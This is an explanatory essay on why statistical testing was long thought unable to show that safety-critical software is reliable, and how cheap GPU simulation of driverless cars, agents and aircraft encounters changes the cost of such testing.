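# Why large-scale testing of machine learning systems has become feasible, and what it can show about safety

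## Why was testing long thought unable to show that software is safe?

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can kill, injure or do serious damage. Aircraft controls, reactor shutdown systems and car brakes are examples, and all of them now use software. Before such a system goes into service, somebody has to show that it will fail rarely enough. Since at least the early 1990s, specialists in software reliability have argued that running the system many times and counting the failures cannot show this where the safety requirement is strictest. They accepted that testing finds faults, but used a short probability calculation to argue that supporting a claim such as "this fails less than once in a billion hours" would take far more testing than anyone could carry out.

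The view that testing cannot show software is safe dates from a time when programmers wrote every rule by hand. It applies more strongly to a learned system, meaning one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from a model fitted to data. A typical example is a car's pedestrian detector. An algorithm adjusts millions of numbers until the model's output mostly agrees with the labels on a large set of photographs, and nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like.

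### Tests, oracles and failure rates

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and judging what it does. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the behaviour was right or wrong. For a program that sorts a list, the oracle can be a few lines of code that check the order. For a pedestrian detector, it is usually a person who has drawn a box around everyone in the photographs beforehand, and who sometimes makes mistakes.

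Test results indicate how a system will perform in service only if the test inputs resemble those it will meet there. A system's operational profile is the set of situations it meets in use and how often each occurs. For a car, this includes how many of its miles are wet, how many are on motorways, and how often a child runs out from between parked cars. A failure rate is the probability of failure per hour, mile or use under stated conditions, and it may not hold under other conditions. Bev Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, remarked that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

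The unit used to measure reliability also matters. Engineers state a reactor protection system's failure probability per demand, because it acts only when something goes wrong, and a flight control system's failure rate per hour, because it works all the time. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that these measures are not interchangeable and that the statistical assumptions behind each need their own justification.

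The main alternative to testing is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody thought to test. Such a proof requires a precise statement of the property and a system small enough to handle. Littlewood thought in 2000 that the limits on size were still strict, and he added that software proved correct against a wrong specification can still fail.

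We can describe software failures with probability even though software does not wear out. In the simple case, a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until someone repairs it. But nobody knows when the outside world will next supply an input that triggers a hidden fault, so failures appear random to a passenger.

### Three divided by p

Suppose a system fails on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, so the result of one does not affect the probability of failure on another. The system completes one run without failing with probability 1 − p, and n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is very nearly e^(−np).

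Now suppose that a tester has seen n runs and no failures, and wants to claim that the true failure probability is below some limit p. A sceptic can always reply that a system sitting exactly at the limit might have been lucky. To answer the sceptic with 95% confidence, the tester chooses n so large that such a system would pass every run at most one time in twenty:

e^(−np) ≤ 0.05, so np ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so n ≥ 3/p.

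Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 4.6/p runs without a failure instead of 3/p. If the tester plans to tolerate one failure, 95% confidence takes about 4.7/p runs. In each case the number of runs is proportional to 1/p, so showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many runs.

Testing is feasible when the reliability claim is modest. Littlewood calculates that about 4,600 demands without failure give 99% confidence that software fails on no more than one in a thousand demands. For one in ten thousand, the number is about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of that larger size on the primary protection software of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England.

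For flight control, however, the usual requirement is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in a billion hours. Under the bound, showing this would take 3 billion hours of running without a failure, which is about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 340 years.

Road deaths fall between these cases. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, its developer would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile).

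### The argument of 1993

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, argued that testing could not show that life-critical software is safe in a 1991 conference paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They published a fuller version, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, in 1993. They defined "ultrareliability" as a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and asked whether any statistical method could show that software had reached it.

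Butler and Finelli's central example is a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With ten copies the wait is 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that the price of fault-tolerant computers would rarely allow more than ten copies. This assumption is the part of their argument that cheaper hardware would weaken most.

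Butler and Finelli also worked out when testing faster than real time would help. The expected test time is the time needed to test one input, multiplied by the number of inputs in a mission and divided by the permitted probability of failure. For a program that needs a tenth of a second per test, this is again 1.14 million years if the program receives ten inputs a second in service, but 1.32 years if it receives one a day and 16 days if it receives one a month. So a system that receives inputs rarely and runs quickly on a test bench can, in principle, be tested enough to be rated ultrareliable. They thought this helped little. A flight controller takes ten or more inputs a second, and the tester can't change that rate, while slower systems usually have longer computations to do for each input. The tester also has to decide whether every answer was right, which often takes longer than producing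 it.

In the same year Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit by a Bayesian method, working out what a rational observer should believe after the test. Littlewood's summary is that after t hours of failure-free running, one can claim only a 50:50 chance that the system will survive another t hours. If the observer begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t failure-free hours the probability of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. For the probability of failure in the next hour to be as low as 10⁻⁹, t must be about a billion hours.

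A Bayesian needs less testing when starting from a stronger belief that the software is reliable. But for a claim of 10⁻⁹, the starting belief must be nearly as strong as the conclusion, and it needs its own justification, which is usually good engineering practice. Littlewood pointed to DO-178B, the aviation industry's 1992 software guideline, which stated no numerical failure rate for software because its drafters found that no available method gave trustworthy results at the level required. Readers could only assume that following the recommended practices was enough. Littlewood accepted that good practice is necessary but saw no evidence that it is sufficient. There was little data on how reliable the products of any given process are, and even good data would give an average rather than the figure for one product.

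These limits don't rule out very reliable software. They apply to what anyone can show before a system goes into service, which Littlewood distinguished from what engineers can achieve. The service records of civil aircraft of the time bore out the claims made for them beforehand, but that of the Ariane 5 rocket, built by equally competent engineers, did not.

### Why debugging records do not rescue the claim

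The 3/p bound uses only the test record of the finished program. Developers have also watched earlier versions fail, repaired them, and seen the program run for longer before failing again. This history seems worth using, and statistical methods called reliability growth models fit a curve to it and extrapolate to the final version.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 over six stages of repair, and the logarithms of these probabilities lie roughly on a straight line. A system with ten inputs a second and a failure limit of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission needs a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the fitted line reaches once 23 bugs are removed. But by that stage the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it by testing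 would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even for a slow system, with one input a minute and tests run at a thousand times real time, the wait was between 19 and 66 years. These estimates assume that the line stays straight for ten or more orders of magnitude beyond the data, which nobody could check.

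Testing brings diminishing returns because bugs differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Those that cause frequent failures show up early. The rest are hard to find, and removing them improves reliability only a little. Littlewood gives figures from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds. The ratio of testing time to mean time to failure had risen from 22 to 70. He also cites a study of large IBM systems by Edward Adams, in which about a third of all the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A program can contain a great many faults of that kind and still pass any test that is practical to run.

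A further difficulty, which Littlewood considered the most serious for safety-critical work, is that the last repair may have introduced a new fault, and nothing in the program's earlier history limits how bad that fault could be. The conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the running time since the repair.

### Why redundancy does not rescue it either

Hardware engineers get very low failure rates from ordinary parts by duplicating them. Software engineers can apply the same idea by having separate teams write three versions of a program from one specification and using the majority output. If each version fails with probability p on a given input, and the failures are independent, the majority is wrong with probability about 3p². Butler and Finelli calculate that if p is one in a million and the program runs once a second, the system's failure probability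 is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, and each version needs only a feasible amount of testing.

This result depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Without it, the same three versions could have a failure probability anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred per hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in 1986 with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, and they rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Part of the explanation is that different programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood describes a less obvious part, which is that some inputs are harder than others. If version A has failed on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so version B is more likely than usual to fail on it too, even if the teams never shared ideas.

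Measuring the overlap to correct for it would require testing for joint failures down to the failure rate in the final claim, which is the original problem again. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. The testers would conclude that the versions fail independently and would report a failure rate hundreds of times better than the true one. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can refute a model of joint failure but can never confirm one for ultrareliable software.

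Experiments agree that redundancy helps in practice, but it is hard to know by how much. Littlewood found one arrangement that makes the benefit easier to estimate, in which a complex main system has a backup so simple that engineers may be able to prove it correct. If tests support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand for the main system, and experts put the probability that the backup contains any fault at one in a hundred, multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁶. Multiplying is easier to justify here because whether the backup contains a fault is a fixed fact about its design, which need not be related to how difficult a particular input is for the main system. The result is a real improvement, but it is still well short of 10⁻⁹ and requires a backup simple enough to prove correct.

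### How many miles for a driverless car?

Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, brought the argument to a wider public in *Driving to Safety* (2016), which estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their lower bound is the 275 million miles derived above. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had by then driven themselves about 1.3 million miles in six years, though driverless fleets have since gone many times as far.

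The 275 million miles must include no deaths. A car as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of achieving that, and a car twice as safe would have about a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how many miles are needed if some deaths occur. Estimating a fatality rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

What policymakers want to know is usually whether the car is safer than a person. Write H for the human rate and L for the car's true rate. The miles needed are

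n = L × ((z₁ + z₂) / (H − L))².

Here z₁ is 1.645, which limits the risk of passing a car that is no better than a human driver to 5%, and z₂ is 0.842, which gives a car that is better an 80% chance of passing. The difference H − L is squared in the denominator, so small improvements take many more miles to demonstrate. If the car is 20% better than human drivers, the test requires 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 100 about 500 years. If it is 5% better, the test requires 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years.

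| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no event at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That it is 20% better than humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileages in the columns for injuries and crashes are much lower, because these events are more common. A fleet can therefore provide solid evidence about crashes long before it can provide any about deaths. Mileage alone does not show whether fewer crashes mean fewer deaths.

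Kalra and Paddock regarded their figures as optimistic. They treated the human rate as a known constant, although human drivers' injuries and crashes often go unreported and the fatality rate changes over time. The fatality rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. According to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, it was 1.19 in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025, so the figure they used is still about right. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence, including simulation and methods that need fewer runs.

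### What the bound takes for granted

All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent, that the system stays the same throughout, and that the tester draws the inputs from the true operational profile. Engineers can make a fair attempt at meeting these assumptions for a protection system in a power station. Each assumption is harder to meet with learned systems, which also start from much higher error rates.

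*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, compares the error rates that safety engineers require with those that machine learning has achieved. Safety engineers commonly require an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or 99.9999999% accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, learned classifiers reduced the error rate from 26% to under 3% in the years after 2012, reaching about 97% accuracy. The committee judges that existing machine learning methods cannot close this gap alone.

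The comparison is rough, because the 3% error rate is per photograph and the 10⁻⁹ failure rate is normally per hour. If every wrong label led to an accident, the gap would be wider than it looks, since at ten images a second 10⁻⁹ per hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. Most wrong labels do no harm, however, because the next image corrects them or radar detects what the camera missed. The National Academies sensibly conclude that engineers must design whole systems that reach the required rate even though their learned parts do not. A few thousand photographs are enough to measure a 3% error rate. The 3/p bound becomes a problem when testing the whole system, because its failures are supposed to be very rare.

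#### No written specification

A test needs an oracle to judge whether the output is correct, and the oracle needs some definition of "correct". In conventional engineering, each component has a written functional specification. According to the National Academies, the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every combination of inputs. It is unclear how one would specify, in terms of pixels, that an image contains a car. The lack of a complete specification hampers proof even more than testing, and the committee concludes that verification "is forced to rely on testing".

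The oracle then depends mostly on people labelling examples. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which calculates how many random test cases a given quality claim requires, notes that obtaining that many labelled examples is usually very time-consuming. A label also shows only whether the model's answer was right, not whether it was based on relevant features. The National Academies mention a classifier that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background. Such a model would pass any test in which only the bears stand in snow.

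#### Very large input spaces

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, carried the older definitions over to learned classifiers. They define the probability of misclassification per random input as

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx,

where x runs over all possible inputs, I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the operational profile, written as a probability density. In words, λ is the share of wrong answers when inputs arrive as they do in use.

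For images, the space of possible x is enormous. The number of possible colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 360,000 digits. Under the 3/p bound, the size of the input space does not affect how many samples a tester needs, though Dong and colleagues suggest that it does. A random sample from the true profile works just as well for a large space as for a small one. The size causes two other problems. First, nobody can write down Op(x) for camera images, so the tester has to trust that some collection of recordings represents it. Second, the tester cannot safely infer from tested inputs how the system will handle similar untested ones. The National Academies observe that in raw pixels every image is far from every other, which makes it hard even to say what the training data cover. Even when two images are close, a classifier may treat them differently, because tiny deliberate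 changes to a picture can flip its output.

The definition of λ also treats successive inputs as independent draws, but successive camera frames are nearly identical. A million frames from one afternoon on one road should therefore count as far fewer than a million runs in the formula.

#### A profile that shifts

A learned model tends to achieve a low average error by doing worse on rare cases, so its average error depends heavily on how rare those cases are. If a scanner misreads 1% of common cases and 30% of unusual ones, its overall error rate is 1.3% in a hospital where 1% of cases are unusual, but 6.8% in one where 20% are. The National Academies describe this as a frequent problem when a hospital uses a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital with a different mix of patients. They also recount a race in which a drone with a learned controller beat the Swiss champion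 by half a second. After the organisers altered the track slightly, the human pilots won easily.

On public roads, the profile also includes things that nobody has listed, such as new kinds of vehicles and obstacles. Developers can train a detector to raise an alarm at anything unfamiliar and test it on unfamiliar objects they have set aside. But the measured error rate holds only if those objects are typical of future surprises, and the National Academies state that nobody can check this before deployment.

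#### A system that keeps changing

Developers usually respond to novelty by collecting examples of it and retraining the model. The National Academies treat this cycle as a requirement for any learned system that works in an open environment. But retraining violates the assumption that the system stays fixed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how products fail formal security evaluation, makes the same observation about certificates: a learned component becomes a new version whenever there is a change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

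Littlewood's conservative rule was to treat a program as new after each repair. A programmer who repairs a conventional program can point to the lines that changed and argue that the rest is the same, but retraining a network can change its answer to any input, including ones it used to get right. A developer may reasonably believe that the new version resembles the old one and deserves some credit for its record, but that assumption needs its own evidence. A fleet of 100 cars needs 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. If the cars receive a retrained model every few months, the test restarts each time under the strict rule, and the fleet never comes close to finishing it.

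## What did cheaper computing change?

A fleet of 100 cars gathers evidence slowly because the cars move at the speed of traffic, but the software that drives them can run faster. A learned system is a file of numbers and a program that does arithmetic with them, so a developer can run ten thousand copies overnight in a simulator, a program that stands in for the world in which the system acts. For some kinds of test, developers can now buy the running time that Butler and Finelli ruled out in 1993 for a modest sum.

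### Copying, resetting and replaying

Human operators are hard to test at scale because they can't be copied and they remember earlier tests. A pilot who met an engine failure in one exercise will half expect it in the next. Track tests of cars are slow because each car does one run at a time, and testers have to reset the dummy between runs and wait out the rain. A learned system with frozen weights and no memory carried over between runs starts its millionth test in the same state as its first. This makes it easier to satisfy the independence that the 3/p bound assumes, as long as the tester also draws each situation independently.

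A tester can also stop a simulated scene, change one thing and run it again. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pictura* to compare two learned drivers. One saw only what its cameras could show, while the other received the exact position of every nearby road user, including those hidden behind buildings. The researchers deleted one road user at a time from 16 scenes, 88,000 times in all, and recorded how much each deletion changed the driver's probability of braking. Deleting a fully hidden road user affected only the second driver, so that driver was relying on information no real car would have. The researchers then had each driver take over the same car at the same recorded moment before a blind corner, hundreds of times, and found that the camera driver approached more slowly. This comparison would be impossible on a test track, because two real approaches to a corner are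 never identical.

Replaying a run exactly takes some engineering. The tester has to use the same random numbers each time, and parallel chips may add numbers in a different order from run to run, which causes tiny differences that can grow.

Testers can also use simulators built for training. Many driving and robotics models learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), which can take billions of simulated steps. Researchers therefore built very fast simulators that run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out the same operation on thousands of numbers at once. The same chips also run the learned model. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only driving model that trains in under a day on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. A single command then runs the model through six driving benchmarks.

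A newer chip does not always make a simulator faster. Yin and colleagues' simulator, which renders camera images on the general-purpose part of the chip, ran 1.5 times as fast on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100. A version that used the chip's dedicated graphics circuits ran on the H100 at 0.2 to 0.7 times its A100 speed, because designers of AI chips give those circuits low priority.

### The precedent of fuzzing

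Ordinary software also got a cheap form of mass testing, called fuzzing, which feeds a program random or garbled input to see whether it breaks. It began in 1988, when Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working over a telephone line during a storm. Noise on the line corrupted his commands, and he was surprised by how many programs crashed. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), Miller, Fredriksen and So fed streams of random characters to nearly 90 standard programs. Between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung on every version of UNIX they tried.

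The method took little work because it checked only whether a program crashed or hung. Either is a fault whatever the program's specification, so nobody had to work out the correct output for each input.

Later fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new parts, and make further changes to those. Since 2016 Google has run a service called OSS-Fuzz, which does this continuously for open-source projects on a large cluster. By Google's count in 2025, it had helped find more than 13,000 security vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects.

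Fuzzers have found a great many faults, but the count doesn't give a failure rate, because fuzzers choose inputs that are likely to break a program, and those inputs look nothing like the operational profile. Fuzzers that look only for crashes also miss programs that return a wrong answer without crashing. And a long period without new faults can mean that the fuzzer isn't reaching the faulty code. In 2024 OSS-Fuzz found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that had probably been there for two decades. It found the flaw only after a language model had written new test programs that exercised parts of the library the human-written ones did not.

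Adding machines brings diminishing returns in finding new bugs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, ran two leading fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but finding linearly more new bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Littlewood's command and control system showed the same pattern.

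Learned systems usually give testers no automatic signal of failure, such as a crash. An image classifier fed pure noise still returns a label. Driving is a partial exception, because a simulator tracks every vehicle's position and can detect a collision without human help, though determining whether the tested car was at fault is harder.

### Thousands of worlds on one chip

Early robot simulators ran on ordinary processors while the learned controller ran on a GPU, and moving data between them took much of the time. Isaac Gym, which Nvidia released in 2021, put the physics on the GPU as well. Its developers reported that training was 100 to 1,000 times faster than with the older arrangement.

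A simulator's speed depends heavily on what it has to compute. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) presents a simulator for surgical robots and reports its speed on one consumer GPU. Balancing a pole on a cart ran at 2.03 million steps a second across 8,192 parallel worlds. Pushing a soft object ran at 8,860 steps a second, and adding worlds beyond about 512 did not increase the speed.

The speed of a driving simulator is usually measured in agent steps per second, where one agent step moves one road user forward by one tick of the clock. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) reached a peak of 2.3 million agent steps a second on one GPU, compared with 15,000 for Nocturne, an older simulator, on 16 processor cores. In the paper's tests, Waymo's GPU simulator, Waymax, ran out of memory with more than 16 worlds at once, though its own developers might have done better. Training drivers to master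 ten recorded traffic scenes took under three minutes in GPUDrive and about ten hours in Nocturne.

The peak figure overstates the simulator's speed because it counts parked cars. GPUDrive runs at about 200,000 steps a second on randomly chosen scenes if only road users with somewhere to go are counted. Part of the improvement over older simulators is due to better programming, not cheaper chips. *SceneFactory* (2026) reports that MetaDrive, another driving simulator, peaks at about 1,390 controlled steps a second because it handles vehicles one after another in a slow programming language. The paper also reports that replacing MetaDrive's physics engine makes no difference to this bottleneck.

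The largest published run comes from Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator in which one small neural network controls every road user and learns by driving among copies of itself. Eight GPUs ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles. Every hour they simulated 7.2 million kilometres, or 42 years of driving, for under $5 per million kilometres. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days.

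### The price of 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's lower bound of 275 million miles without a death is about 443 million kilometres. At Gigaflow's speed and price, the same eight GPUs would simulate that distance in 61 hours for at most about $2,200. Driving it on real roads, at Kalra and Paddock's average of 25 miles an hour, would take 11 million hours. One safety driver per car, at an assumed $20 an hour, would cost $220 million in wages alone, about 100,000 times as much as the simulation.

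The price per kilometre includes the cost of training the network, so a test alone should cost less. But the kilometres appear to be a total over every vehicle in every world. If the tester wants only one tested car per world, with the rest as traffic, then only one vehicle in 150 counts in the fullest worlds, and the cost rises to about $330,000. The safety drivers' wages are still several hundred times that amount.

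The simulated miles also produce enough failures to count. In a long evaluation with all drivers set to behave safely, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that their network travelled more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. At that rate, 275 million miles would include up to about 150 incidents, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 16% with 95% confidence if incidents occur independently. The researchers compare their result with a figure of 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers, but the comparison is loose because the simulated drivers shared the road only with copies of themselves and received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of detecting them in camera images. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to work towards the same results with an open-source simulator and a modified training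 process, but its models did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

Simulation at these speeds would greatly shorten even the test for flight control. The required 3 billion failure-free hours come to about 10¹⁴ steps for a controller that takes ten inputs a second. At a million steps a second, one GPU would need 3.4 years, compared with 340,000 in real time, and a hundred GPUs would need less than two weeks. This calculation leaves out the controller's own computing time and assumes a simulated aircraft as simple as GPUDrive's cars, which are boxes that follow a few equations of motion. Results from such a crude simulator would be weak evidence of how the controller would perform in a real aircraft.

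### One factor of ten at a time

Under the 3/p bound, if computing becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget can support a claim of a failure rate only ten times lower. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys in new AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years and grows tenfold in a little under six. If the trend lasted, a tester who can afford to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 runs today would have to wait about 29 years to support a claim of one in a billion with the same budget and test.

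The trend is uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI bases its estimates on purchase prices and the chips' theoretical peak speed, and a simulator with a lot of irregular geometry may gain much less than the peak figure suggests.

Waiting for cheaper chips is a slow way to meet strict requirements. Rewriting the simulator has sometimes made it 100 times faster in one step, but a developer can achieve gains like that only a limited number of times.

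### Adding cameras

Gigaflow and GPUDrive leave out most of what makes driving hard for a machine, because they give their vehicles the positions and speeds that a real car has to work out from its sensors. Testing the whole system requires generating images, and the amount of computing needed depends on how realistic they are.

Simple images take fairly little computing to draw. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) drew a world of plain boxes and strips from each driver's viewpoint and reached 50,000 agent steps a second on one GPU. A month later, Yin and colleagues reached up to 500,000 on a newer chip, with four small camera images for each vehicle at each step. Neither group attempted realistic images, which Yin and colleagues describe as "prohibitively expensive" at the scale they needed.

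*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) shows how much computing realistic images require. OmniDreams is a world model, a learned model that generates the next camera frames from past ones and the car's actions. One of Nvidia's GB300 chips generates 68 frames a second for a single camera, and real time requires 30. With four cameras, one chip generates only 12 frames a second for each, while sixteen chips together generate 105. Using sixteen chips makes the simulation faster but less efficient, since each chip contributes fewer than 7 frames a second per camera, down from 12.

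At these speeds, 11 million hours of driving would take 4.9 million chip-hours with one camera and 27.5 million with four. The table uses an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour for OmniDreams and leaves out the cost of running the driving model.

| Method of covering 275 million miles | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract traffic, every vehicle counted (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues) | 61 hours on eight GPUs | $2,200 |
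| Abstract traffic, one vehicle in 150 counted | 9,200 hours on eight GPUs | $330,000 |
| Realistic video, one camera (*NVIDIA OmniDreams*) | 4.9 million chip-hours | $19 million |
| Realistic video, four cameras | 27.5 million chip-hours | $110 million |
| Real roads, safety drivers' wages only | 11 million hours | $220 million |

Simulating four realistic cameras removes most of the price advantage over real driving. Nobody gets hurt in a simulation, and a thousand chips can work at once, but a developer would not casually repeat a test at that price.

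Under Littlewood's strict rule, testing must start again from zero whenever a model is retrained. A developer who retrains every month could repeat the 275 million miles each time in abstract traffic for about $27,000 a year. With four realistic cameras, the same tests would cost $1.3 billion a year. Developers therefore have a strong reason to run most of their tests in the cheaper simulator, which omits the perception system they have just retrained.

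*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid generating images. Many driving models first convert camera images into an internal summary of the scene and then plan from the summary. FlowSim predicts the next summary directly from the previous one and a description of the road, in 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step, and the unchanged planner works from that prediction. On two public driving datasets, the planner behaved about as it did with real images, and the match was often closer than with simulated images. FlowSim saves computation by skipping the stage that turns images into a summary, so it can't reveal new mistakes in that stage, such as a failure to notice a pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat.

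### Large models and agents

Testing takes computing power to run the tested system as well as the simulator. Gigaflow's network has 6 million weights, or parameters, and eight GPUs could compute 7.4 million of its driving decisions a second. Some newer driving models are more than a thousand times larger and reason in words before they act. *Patronus* (2026) reports a demonstration with a 10-billion-parameter driving model on one consumer GPU. A single round of the model's reasoning took a median of 10.9 seconds, and the simulation ran at about half real-time speed. At that speed, 11 million hours of driving would occupy the GPU for 22 million hours. A data centre would run the tests more cheaply than a desktop computer, but still not as cheaply as Gigaflow's.

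Language models show the same effect. In 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis spent about $2,767 running OpenAI's o1, which writes out long chains of reasoning, through seven benchmarks, and about $109 on GPT-4o, which answers more directly. The price of each unit of output has kept falling since then, but the newest models produce so much more output per task that running them through a benchmark has tended to cost more.

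Costs are higher still for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at tasks for about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 per attempt. At this price, the 3,000 failure-free attempts needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 would cost about $5,500, and the 3 million needed for one in a million about $5.5 million.

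These figures rise in proportion to the length of the task. If an attempt costs $100, the 3 million attempts needed to support a rate of one in a million cost $300 million. A tester can't speed up a single attempt much, because the agent takes as long to produce its text in a test as in use, and it may also have to wait for real websites and programs to respond. If the task takes the agent eight hours, 3 million attempts amount to about 2,700 years of running time, so finishing within a month would take about 33,000 copies running continuously.

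## What can a simulator test?

Speed and price determine how many tests a developer can run, but a test can expose a failure only if the simulator includes its cause. A billion miles in a simulator without rain will not show that a car's cameras work poorly in rain. The contents of a simulator are easiest to examine in aircraft collision avoidance, where engineers have relied on mass simulation since the 1980s and have published many of their models.

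Large airliners carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. In the last minute before a possible collision, it issues an instruction to climb, descend or level off. TCAS is the final layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. Programmers wrote its rules by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, a computer calculated the best response to each situation from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, so ACAS X is closer to a learned system.

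### The parts of a simulated encounter

A simulated test of TCAS starts with a scenario that sets the positions, speeds and headings of two aircraft about a minute before they come closest. A model then determines what the people involved do, including the pilot who receives the instruction and the pilot of the other aircraft. The standard pilot in these tests waits five seconds, then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g until the aircraft reaches the required rate of climb or descent.

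The simulator models the aircraft's motion and gives TCAS imperfect sensor measurements, such as the other aircraft's altitude in steps of 25 or 100 feet. It can test the real software. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes simulations of TCAS and ACAS X that ran compiled programs from the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

The last part is the rule that scores the outcome. Engineers count a near mid-air collision whenever two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. This rule is unambiguous and takes little computation to check. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that it lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. They cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events would be an actual collision.

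### Random encounters from radar data

Real near-collisions are too rare to supply enough scenarios, so engineers generate artificial ones that resemble real traffic. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes how they do this. The team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory collected data from 130 American radars and picked out pairs of aircraft that came close enough to involve a collision avoidance system. The research organisation MITRE had built the first model of this kind in 1984 from 1,683 encounters, and it represented only vertical motion. The new model used 393,077 encounters from 24 million flight hours, according to *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009).

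The model describes each aircraft by variables such as its altitude band, class of airspace, speed, rate of climb and rate of turn. The researchers counted how often each value followed another in the radar tracks. For example, they calculated what share of aircraft descending at a given rate, in a given altitude band and class of airspace, were still descending at that rate one step later. To generate an encounter, a program draws a starting state according to its frequency in the data, then repeatedly uses these shares to draw the next state until the aircraft have passed each other.

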